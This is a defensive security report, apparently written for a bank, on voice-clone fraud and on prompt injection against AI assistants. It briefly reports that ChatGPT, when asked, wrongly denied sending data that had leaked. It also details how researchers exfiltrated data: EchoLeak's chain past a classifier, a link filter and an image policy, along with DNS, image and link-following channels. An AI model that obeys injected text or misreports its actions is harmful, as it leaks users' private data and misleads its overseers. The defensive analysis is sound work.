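The detector's value depends on what mistakes cost. It raises about 210 false alarms for each clone it catches. If each false alarm costs £3 in staff time then, ignoring the detector's price, it saves money only when the average clone it stops would have cost the bank more than about £630. If a missed fake costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, as the contest assumes, Larkfield would do better to switch the detector off.

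The bank can raise the share of alarms that are real by using the detector only on risky requests. Suppose 20,000 of the calls are requests to pay someone new or change a phone number, and 80 of the 100 clones are among them. The detector would then catch 76 clones and raise about 400 false alarms, so 16% of alarms would be real. But if the extra check is quick enough to use on those 400 innocent callers, the bank could require it for every risky request, and the detector would matter much less.

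### Official rules and banks' decisions

NIST bans voice comparison. Its 2025 standard accepts fingerprints and faces, but only together with a physical device, and a system that uses faces must include spoof detection. NIST writes the standard for US government services, so it doesn't bind a private bank, though it may affect the bank's suppliers. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for the new version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

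New York's financial regulator has been more cautious. In an October 2024 letter about the risks of AI, it asked the companies it supervises to consider avoiding voice, video and text messages as ways of confirming identity, and to use methods that deepfakes cannot imitate, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Managing Cybersecurity Risks Arising from AI* (2024). The law firm Goodwin (2024) notes that the letter adds no requirements to the existing regulation.

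That regulation is binding. Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Artificial-Intelligence-Related Cybersecurity Risks* (2024) reports that, from November 2025, companies must use multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two different kinds of evidence, for anyone who accesses their systems, including customers. A New York bank can therefore keep its voice check but would struggle to justify relying on voice alone.

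Banks have mostly talked about adding more security checks. American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing, and 20% had no formal plan. The question covered deepfakes in general, so the answers don't show how many attacks involved a telephone voice check. Stearns Bank told American Banker that it combines biometrics at login with other factors and warning signs such as a change of device. It argued against abandoning biometrics altogether. None of the banks in the article had withdrawn a telephone voice check.

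The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a Federal Reserve conference that AI has "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. That overstates the evidence, since the verifier in Hong and colleagues' test still stopped some clones from every system, but a thief who can keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed.

### What a thief would have to steal instead

The best way to compare replacements is by what they demand of a thief who already has a perfect clone of the customer's voice.

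| Replacement | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|
| Code by text message | Control of the customer's phone number, or a customer who reads out the code |
| Code from an app or small device | The device, or a customer who reads out the code |
| Confirmation in the bank's app | The customer's unlocked phone, or a customer who approves the request |
| Call-back to the number on file | Control of that number |
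| Passkey | The customer's device and a way to unlock it, or access to a synchronised copy of the key |

A thief can take over a phone number by persuading the mobile company to move it to a new SIM card. NIST restricts the use of authentication codes sent over the phone network, and advises services to check for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending one. The same check makes sense before a call-back.

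App confirmation avoids the phone network, but customers can approve a request without thinking. Some thieves send repeated requests until the customer accepts one just to make them stop. NIST no longer allows a service to show the same code in two places and ask the customer to confirm that the codes match. The customer must instead transfer a code from one place to the other. On a call, the employee could read out a number for the customer to type into the app. A thief on that call could still phone the real customer at the same time, pretend to be the bank and pass the number on. The app should therefore state exactly what the customer is approving, such as a new payee or a change of address.

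Passkeys are the hardest to steal by deception. The customer's device holds a secret key, and the bank holds a matching public key that can check signatures made with the secret key but cannot create them. At login, the bank sends a random number. The customer unlocks the device, which signs the number with the secret key, and the bank checks the signature. The device uses the key only with the bank's real web address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. The customer also has no code to read out to a stranger.

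But a passkey doesn't work over an ordinary phone call. Larkfield could ask customers to sign in to its app with a passkey and start the call from there, so the employee knows who is calling before anyone speaks. Customers without a smartphone would need another option, such as a code-generating device or a printed card of single-use codes, which NIST also permits. A thief would have to steal or copy the card, or talk the customer into reading from it.

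Customers also lose their phones, and many will then call the bank. If a matching voice is enough to register a new phone, a thief with a cloned voice can register one and use it to approve everything else. NIST treats changing a registered phone number as adding a new means of authentication, which has its own requirements. Larkfield could ask for another factor the customer already has, or for identity documents at a branch. It could also send a warning to the old number before the change takes effect.

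## Keeping a cloned voice from persuading staff

When a colleague phones Larkfield's finance department, no software checks the voice. The employee who answers has to judge whether they recognise the caller and decide whether to act. In February 2026, a voice that sounded familiar helped fraudsters take €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank.

### The Fideuram fraud

Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The sender asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction and, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), alluded to technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly. The sender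 requested nearly €100 million, which Il Post calls normal for this kind of deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

Then someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, head of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, phoned Molesini. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised the voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), but the fraudsters had generated it with AI, and Nastasi knew nothing about the deal. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then listed the companies and account numbers to pay. Molesini told the finance director to go ahead, and the money left in a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

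Fideuram's internal controls soon raised an alarm. A Chinese bank sent back more than €40 million, and prosecutors in Milan and Lisbon traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. At least €36 million is still missing, and the thieves have turned it into cryptocurrency. These sums total €89 million, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained.

This account is unofficial. Reuters relies on two unnamed sources, il Giornale and Il Post both retell a story from *Corriere della Sera*, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. None of the three articles cites a recording or a forensic analysis, so the use of AI is less certain than the transfers. That uncertainty hardly matters to a defender, because the checks that stop a cloned voice also stop a good human impressionist.

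| Step | Check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp message from the "chief executive" | Phone Messina on a number from the group's own directory |
| Call from the "lawyer" | Hang up and phone the law firm on a number already on file |
| Emails with account details | Confirm every new payee with the firm by phone before entering it |
| Chairman's instruction to the finance director | The finance director separately confirms the deal with Intesa |
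| Transfers abroad | Hold large payments to new payees for a day, and limit their total |

The articles don't describe Fideuram's payment rules, so it is unclear whether the bank lacked these checks or somebody skipped them. The message, the call and the emails seemed to confirm one another, although all came from the same fraudsters. Every contact in the published accounts was incoming, and one call from staff to Messina or Nastasi would probably have ended the fraud.

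### A chief executive, then a lawyer

American prosecutors allege that another group used the same pair of characters for more than a year and a half. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three men over an alleged $129 million fraud. "Super intelligence" is the prosecutors' term for the technology. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom, and extradition requests are pending, so no court has yet tested the allegations.

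ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), citing court documents, says the group targeted thousands of companies. An employee, often in accounting, would get an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential transaction. The group then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call. Next, someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm gave the employee payment instructions. One defendant allegedly had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), the script included lines meant to keep employees from discussing the matter with colleagues.

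The prosecutors list six victims, who lost between $2.7 million and $11.6 million each and about $31.9 million in total. If the other victims lost similar amounts, roughly two dozen companies paid, out of thousands that the group approached, so most targets probably weren't deceived. But each success brought in several million dollars, so the scheme could be profitable even if nearly every attempt failed.

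In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in Hong Kong to a similar fraud. Il Post, which doesn't name the company, reports that a message about a confidential transaction made an employee suspicious. The employee then tested that suspicion in a video conference that the fraudsters had arranged, where a generated likeness of the finance chief confirmed the request.

### Whether people can hear the difference

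Several experiments have measured how well people detect cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans using ElevenLabs's commercial service. One group of 304 people, who didn't know that some of the voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and judged whether both came from the same person. A second group of 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or generated.

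Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test of the first kind in *VIPBench*, collecting 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on recordings, clones and blended voices of 100 public figures. The table gives the share of "same person" answers in the two studies.

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average over pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
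| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

In both studies, listeners accepted clones less often than genuine voices, but far more often than they mistook one person for another. Genuine voices may have scored lower in the second study because the clips were harder to match. Tang and Groh took clips from different interviews and podcasts, whereas the volunteers in the earlier study recorded all their clips through one web application.

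Tang and Groh's listeners judged 41% of clones to be somebody else, but they made the same judgement about 31% of genuine pairs. That judgement was therefore only 1.3 times as common for clones as for real recordings. An employee who hung up whenever a voice sounded slightly wrong would hang up on many genuine callers and still accept most clones.

Asking listeners directly whether a voice is artificial works little better. Barrington and colleagues' second group correctly labelled 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices, when guessing would give 50%. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many with accuracies between 60% and 80%.

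People did worse on the openings of scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had people and AI voices read the same scripts about bank fraud, taxes and prizes. Participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, often with moderate or high confidence. They paid attention to hesitations and filler words, but these couldn't help because the researchers had written the same "um"s into both versions. With only 22 participants and 16 clips, the study isn't good evidence that people in general do worse than chance, and the low score may mean that the two human readers happened to sound stilted. The AI voices were also stock voices rather than copies of anyone.

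Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices, while an employee may have worked with the supposed caller for years. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people form detailed and robust impressions of their friends' and partners' voices, so a clone that fools a stranger may not fool a friend or partner. The evidence on acquaintances is less reassuring. In one experiment covered by the review of earlier studies, participants who heard a clone of a professor they knew identified it correctly only 37% of the time. Molesini also knew the lawyer whose voice he thought he heard.

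Evidence on training is mixed. The same review cites a study in which training sessions improved detection, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to generated voices without making their answers more accurate. Even if training works in the laboratory, detection would be harder on the phone, where people are thinking about the request and have no reason to examine the voice.

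### Calls without a human caller

Fraudsters can also automate the calls. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that connects an LLM and a speech generator to the phone network. Vishing, or voice phishing, means tricking people by phone into giving away information.

The researchers recruited 240 people to play employees of a fictitious company. Each received a mix of public and sensitive information and answered calls from three ViKing bots with different goals and personalities. The participants didn't know the callers were machines. The experiment ran in four waves, each with a new group and stronger warnings about revealing information to strangers. Many participants gave away sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned. In a review of this work, Bhatti and colleagues describe the disclosure rates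 as "substantial".

Participants risk nothing by giving away invented data, so real employees might be more careful. They might also be less careful, because they may be busy and won't have seen an introductory video about the study. Either way, a low success rate per call is still a risk when calls cost little. Suppose a bot phones 100 Larkfield employees and each has a 2% chance of revealing a useful detail. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one reveals something is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

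Warnings are therefore a weak defence on their own. It is safer to ensure that the details one employee might give away, such as a staff number or a manager's name, aren't enough to authorise anything.

### Help desks that reset passwords

Help desk staff have often never heard the voice of the employee a caller claims to be, so an attacker may not need to clone it. In 2025 the consumer goods company Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, over a 2023 intrusion. Clorox alleges that the attacker phoned the help desk and asked for new passwords, and that staff provided them without checking who was calling. Cognizant disputes responsibility. American and allied security agencies have warned that members of Scattered Spider, a criminal group, also pose as employees and ask help desks for password resets.

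Retool, a software company, suffered an intrusion in 2023. It said that an attacker phoned an employee, pretended to be from the IT team and used a copy of a real colleague's voice to obtain a login code. The evidence for the clone is the company's own statement. A stricter help desk would not have helped because the attacker was imitating IT staff, so employees also need a way to check that a caller from IT is genuine.

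Many reports of help desk fraud mention AI because cloning would have been possible. A defender should count a case as voice cloning only if there is a recording, an analysis or at least a direct statement from the victim. Otherwise a company may buy a spoof detector when its actual problem is that staff reset passwords for anyone who asks.

Larkfield's help desk can verify every caller's identity without relying on their voice. Before a reset, the help desk employee ends the call and phones the number in the personnel file, or asks the caller's manager to log in to the bank's system and confirm the request. People who have lost their phone can go to an office with identification. Nobody should be able to change the number on file and get a reset in the same call, because an attacker could then direct the call-back to their own phone. Resets for accounts with wide access, such as those of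 system administrators, should require a second approver.

### What the loss figures count

No figure in these sources measures losses from cloned voices alone. CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026) cites the FBI's complaint centre as recording 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, an average of roughly $40,000 per complaint. "AI-related" is a much wider category than voice cloning, so Larkfield can't use the figure to estimate how likely it is to receive such a call.

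Complaints can also undercount or overcount the use of AI, because some victims never learn that a voice was artificial and others may blame AI for the work of a skilled impersonator. CaraComp says the FBI considers its own total a likely undercount, which is plausible because companies have reasons to keep quiet about such losses.

CaraComp sells face-recognition software, and its own claims deserve more caution than the FBI's count. It says three seconds of audio can produce a voice match of around 85%, but it cites no study and doesn't say whether the figure measures similarity, the share of listeners fooled or something else. A bank can learn more from its own records by counting the payment requests that failed a call-back and adding up what they would have cost.

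### Payment rules that don't depend on the voice

A call-back is the cheapest protection. The employee ends the call and phones the supposed requester on a number the bank already holds. If Larkfield makes 200 large payments to new payees a year and each call takes ten minutes, this adds about 33 hours of work. The call-back fails if the employee uses a number from the email or the caller, or if a fraudster has already changed the stored number. A video meeting is no substitute if the requester sends the invitation, as Arup's employee discovered.

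Often the employee never makes the call, because the supposed chief executive claims to be on a plane or says the deal is so confidential that a single question could ruin it. Larkfield can name two or three people, such as the head of legal affairs, whom staff may consult about any transaction, however secret. If a caller forbids staff to consult them, that is a good reason to stop the transaction.

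Requiring a second approver helps only if that person checks something new. Suppose a story would convince each of two approvers 20% of the time. If they investigate separately, it convinces both 4% of the time, but if the second trusts the first, it still convinces both 20% of the time. At Fideuram the payment involved both the chairman and the finance director, but the published accounts mention no separate check by the director. The second approver should not report to the first, and should contact the other party independently.

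Delaying a payment gives the real executive time to notice the fraud, but only if somebody tells them about the request. Larkfield's payment system could automatically notify the supposed requester through the internal directory and hold the money until the next day. Fraudsters invent deadlines to avoid such delays, but some real deals are urgent too. For those, the bank can set up and check payees as soon as negotiations begin. Larkfield should also know in advance whom to phone if the money has already gone. Fideuram's quick alert to other banks and the authorities helped recover more than half of its €95 million.

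Software can easily enforce limits by amount, but choosing the right limit is harder. Five of the six losses listed by the American prosecutors were under $5.3 million, so a $10 million threshold would have covered only one of them. Fideuram had the opposite problem, since such a large sum didn't look unusual there. Fraudsters can also split a payment to stay under the limit. If extra checks start at €1 million, ten transfers of €900,000 avoid them unless the limit applies to the total paid to new payees over several days.

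All four rules are useless if a senior person can suspend them by phone, because a fraudster will imitate that person. Larkfield's payment software should hold the money until both approvers have logged in and recorded their checks, with no override for executives. The chief executive can also promise in writing that no employee will be penalized for delaying a payment to verify it, even if the bank loses a deal as a result. This protects junior staff, but at Fideuram the fraudsters deceived the chairman, so the rules must also cover requests from the most senior people.

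Larkfield can test this with staged calls that use the cloned voices of executives who have agreed to it. It can measure success by how many employees call back before acting, whether or not they believed the voice.

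## Tracing how outside text can draw private data out of an assistant

Larkfield's customer-service assistant reads email from anyone who writes to the bank, looks up account records and sends replies. If the model follows instructions in an email, a thief may be able to get those records with a single message, without fooling an employee on the phone.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

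The system prompt, an employee's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so nothing enforces which parts the model treats as instructions. Developers separate the parts with markers, but because the markers are also tokens, they only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email. They can't prevent it the way a file permission prevents an unauthorized action.

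A rule to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't suit the bank either. Willison argues that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and Larkfield wants the assistant to follow an instruction such as "Please send me last month's statement" when it comes from the account holder. But the words of an email can't prove who sent it.

In 2022, Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating indirect prompt injection in 2023, when hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules.

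### What makes theft possible

An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Larkfield's assistant has all three. If the bank closed every outward route, a hijacked assistant could still mislead an employee or damage a record, but it couldn't send account details to a thief.

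A single tool can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is the official connector that lets AI agents use GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent using it could read public bug reports that anyone can file, access private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see. A company can also create the combination by accident when it connects a mail reader from one supplier to a web tool from another. The suppliers may not know about each other's tools, so the company has to check the combination itself.

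### Mapping Larkfield's assistant

Larkfield can do this by making three lists. Each has some obvious entries and others that are easy to miss.

| List | Obvious entries | Entries that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text the assistant reads | Customers' emails | Attachments, text inside images, comments typed into web forms, case notes that quote an email, web pages, error messages from tools |
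| Records it can reach | Account records | Earlier conversations, the employee's mailbox and files, passwords saved in documents, its own system prompt |
| Ways out | Outgoing mail | Links and images in its answers, web requests, name lookups, notes that a customer can see |

For the list of text, who could have written each item matters more than where the bank stores it. Willison's running record of data-theft techniques includes a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a customer's support email automatically became a ticket in a company's internal system. A programmer's AI assistant then read the ticket and, at least some of the time, followed instructions in it to send out a secret key. Cursor, which makes the assistant, called this a known issue and advised customers to connect only to sources with trusted content. This advice is hard to follow when a company's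 own ticket system contains emails from strangers.

People may not be able to see the text. Researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, hid instructions in an image by making the writing too faint for the human eye. When a user gave a screenshot of the image to the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, the assistant followed the instructions. Willison couldn't tell from Brave's report whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw.

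The list of records should cover everything the assistant's login can open, even if the assistant rarely opens most of it. A typical email concerns one customer, but if the login can open 400,000 accounts, an injected instruction might reach any of them, so the list should include all 400,000.

### How data gets out without a sent message

The list of ways data can get out needs the most care, because an assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, which can also carry extra text. If the model writes an image address that ends in a customer's balance, the balance appears in that server's log as soon as the browser requests the image, even if no image comes back. A link can carry the same information, but someone has to click it or a program has to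 open it to prepare a preview.

Name lookups are even less visible. Before a computer connects to a website, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numeric address. A lookup for a new name under a domain normally goes to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can read any data in the name. A firewall that blocks the connection afterwards is too late, because the lookup has already sent the data. A full name can have up to 253 characters, enough for about ten card numbers.

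Companies often respond by approving a list of addresses and blocking all others. This works only if an attacker can't read what arrives at any approved address. Willison has recorded several lists that didn't meet this condition. Superhuman, an email service, let its assistant's answers load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can store text in a web address, so instructions injected through an email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. PromptArmor, a security company, found that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own file service, so an attacker could supply their own account key and have the agent upload the victim's files to the attacker's account. Willison doesn't mention a fix in his January 2026 note on that demonstration.

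An assistant can leak private data even when it can't write its own web addresses. Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, but the tool could also follow links on a page it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this with a site that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out private details by choosing which links to follow. Each visit revealed one letter, so a ten-letter surname would take ten visits. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

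### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, found a way to steal data from it with one email. The team called the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account of the attack.

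The email could come from any address. It contained only text, so a malware scanner had nothing to catch. Microsoft also used a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them from the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia points out that such an email is inherently hard to detect because it could be a real request to a colleague. Developers also have few good examples of real injections to train a classifier on.

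The email did nothing until Copilot retrieved it. Retrieval software commonly turns each passage into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, much as a voice check compares voices. Microsoft hasn't published Copilot's exact method, so the researchers couldn't calculate which words would work best. They wrote a long email covering many routine office subjects. If the software split the email into passages, each passage would give it another chance to match an employee's question. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

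Copilot's context window then held the stranger's email alongside the company's private information. The email contained an instruction to find the most sensitive item in the window and put it into a web address. The attacker didn't have to know what secrets the company had, because the model would choose one. No safeguard stopped text from outside the company from controlling how Copilot used the company's data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the core of the attack.

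Microsoft had tried to prevent such leaks with a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before employees could click on them. But Markdown, the notation Copilot used to format its answers, allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. An employee who clicked on one of those links would have sent the secret to an outside site.

The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which the browser would try to load automatically. The image got through the same gap in the filter, but the browser blocked it. Microsoft's content security policy listed the sites from which the page could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

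However, the policy did allow the browser to contact many of Microsoft's own services, so the researchers looked for one that would pass a request on. A SharePoint service did, but only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service had no such condition and would fetch any address it received. The browser could therefore contact Teams, and Teams would contact the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

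Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee. The email also contained a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image.

Each of these safeguards was reasonable, but Aim Labs worked on them one by one until it found a way through each, then combined the results in one email. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates underestimates the risk from an attacker who can do that. For example, if the classifier, the link filter and the image policy each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 1,000 would get past all three. An attacker who had already found a way past each safeguard would succeed more often.

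EchoLeak was a demonstration that Aim Labs reported privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and both companies published the details on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Customers were nevertheless exposed for about four months after the report, and Ravia knew of no setting administrators could have changed to prevent the attack. Aim Labs also used the discovery to promote its own protective software, but the evidence for the fix and the severity rating doesn't depend on its claims.

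Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The description is fair in the sense that companies were using the product, but it would be misleading to suggest that a criminal stole data. Researchers had already been getting data out of commercial chatbots for two years, and Willison lists cases from April 2023 onwards in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Many earlier demonstrations relied on a user pointing the chatbot at the attacker's text. EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee only had to ask an ordinary work question that led the assistant to retrieve the attacker's email.

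In June 2026, after EchoLeak had been fixed, the security company Varonis published another chain of flaws in Copilot, in its enterprise search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that an attacker could steal emails, meeting details, private files and login codes if an employee clicked one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address and passed Copilot search text that contained the attacker's instructions. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), the data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. As Teams did in EchoLeak, a trusted service carried the data to an untrusted place. Like EchoLeak, this was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft has fixed the flaws.

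### Public forms that reach internal agents

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed that attackers could use forms to inject instructions into agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, so an attacker may not even need an employee's email address. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both findings.

Salesforce customers use public forms to collect enquiries from possible buyers, known as leads. Anyone could enter any text in these forms without logging in. When an Agentforce agent later processed the enquiry, it could treat the text as trusted instructions and email other leads' details to the attacker. Text in a Microsoft SharePoint form could similarly make an agent send customer data to an outside email address. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak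 Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the Microsoft flaw, CVE-2026-21520, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and that both companies have issued fixes.

Web forms are risky because the text people submit soon looks like company data. An email arrives with an outside sender's address, but a comment from a web form may sit in a customer database for weeks, next to entries by staff, before an agent reads it. Larkfield might have the same problem with the "reason for your enquiry" box on its website.

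Agentforce had leaked data through a similar form before. In September 2025, Noma Security demonstrated ForcedLeak, an attack that sent leads' details out through an image. Salesforce's list of approved image sites included a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted sites. Seven months later, Capsule got data out by email instead.

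Willison has noticed this pattern in many products. Vendors usually fix a leak by closing the route the data took, but the model can still follow a stranger's instructions. When a supplier tells Larkfield that it has fixed an injection flaw, the bank should ask whether the change affects what the model obeys, what it can read or where it can send data. If the supplier closed only one route, the bank needs to check the others.

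Reports can also confuse a demonstration with a theft. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the April findings as actual harm because the flaws "were exploited in practice", but CSO Online and Security Boulevard describe only what researchers showed was possible. Anyone who uses such a database to count attacks may therefore include research demonstrations.

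### ChatGPT's hidden route through name lookups

ChatGPT can write and run computer code in a closed environment, which OpenAI had blocked from connecting to the internet. OpenAI had also limited what web searches could send out of a conversation, and it required a user's approval before a customised version of ChatGPT could send data to an outside service. The approval box showed the data and its destination.

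Name lookups still worked, though, and nobody had treated them as a way of sending data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how the researchers put pieces of a conversation into the names that the environment looked up, then reassembled the pieces on their own server. ChatGPT displayed no warning and asked for no approval. The same route could also carry commands back into the environment.

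The leak could start when a user pasted in a prompt written by the attacker, perhaps from a web page offering tips for better results. The attacker could also build the instructions into a customised ChatGPT and wait for people to use it. A pasted prompt looks like the user's own request, and neither method relies on an email or document that the assistant should treat as suspect. Larkfield's list of outside text should therefore also include prompts that employees find online or pass around the office.

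The researchers built a "personal doctor" for their demonstration. A user uploaded laboratory results, described some symptoms and received a medical assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it replied that it had not. A model's answer to that question is weak evidence, because the model may have no record of what the underlying software transmitted. An investigator needs the network logs, including the log of domain name lookups.

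The example also shows that a narrow channel can still do harm. Sending a long medical file through name lookups would be slow and conspicuous, but the model can read the file first and send only the conclusion, which may be the part worth stealing. At Larkfield, one sentence could identify a customer and reveal that the bank is about to refuse them a loan.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously. In November, researchers found another way to get chats out of ChatGPT, even with its restrictive Lockdown Mode on. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) attributes this to a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web content, which OpenAI has also fixed.

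### Grok's chat histories

Some leaks become public before the vendor fixes them. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI demonstrated that asking xAI's assistant Grok to summarise a hostile web page could expose the user's chat history, without a further click or any warning. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) states that the company reported the problem to xAI in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, also describes the leak as continuing. Neither account describes criminals using the attack to steal data.

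The private data in this case was what people had typed into the assistant. Employees paste customers' letters, draft contracts and questions about colleagues into chatbots that their organisation might consider safe because they have no connection to company files. If such a chatbot can also open web pages, it has all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

### A supplier's request for local data

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, was caught sending instructions to other people's AI agents. A developer was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal work, some requests began to return a long block of English text instead of the usual answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained requests for the computer's login name and internet address,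 the user's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and available tools.

The developer's tests suggested that the text came from Alibaba Cloud itself rather than from somebody tampering with the connection. The company then confirmed this, saying that a high rate of requests from an agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse and that it had wanted the details only for security purposes. That doesn't fully explain what happened, since the developer later got the same response to a single request. Another user couldn't reproduce the response.

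The developer supplied none of the information, and nothing shows that any agent complied. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data. The case is neither a researcher's demonstration nor a known theft. The company has promised to stop returning such measures as prompts, but it is unclear whether it has fully done so.

A response from a major supplier's tool may be unsafe for an agent to obey, even if Larkfield reasonably trusts the tool and a valid security certificate confirms that the response came from that supplier. The bank should list even routine error messages as outside text. It should also list the assistant's instructions and tools as private data, because a thief could use them to plan a better attack.

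## Finding what a hijacked agent could do or break

Even if Larkfield closes every route by which its assistant could leak data, a stranger's email could still make the assistant block a customer's card or delete a complaint.

### Acting with someone else's permissions

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has permissions that the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets it to use them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into working software, could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held a file of billing records. A user with no access to that file told the compiler to save output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

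Ordinary software can avoid this by checking whether the person who made a request has permission for it. With an agent, the software receives only a request from the assistant, logged in on an employee's behalf, and has no way to check who wrote the instruction behind it. The business site CTech, covering research by the security company Zenity, describes agents that use the user's own identity and connected accounts to follow planted instructions. The log will show an authorised employee taking an action they never requested.

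Vendors can fix bugs in an agent, but no patch changes the authority it carries while it works, according to Borah's *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (2026). NHIMG's *Claude in Chrome and the confused deputy problem for AI tools* says an organisation is accountable if it lets an assistant make security decisions based on signals that an attacker controls.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

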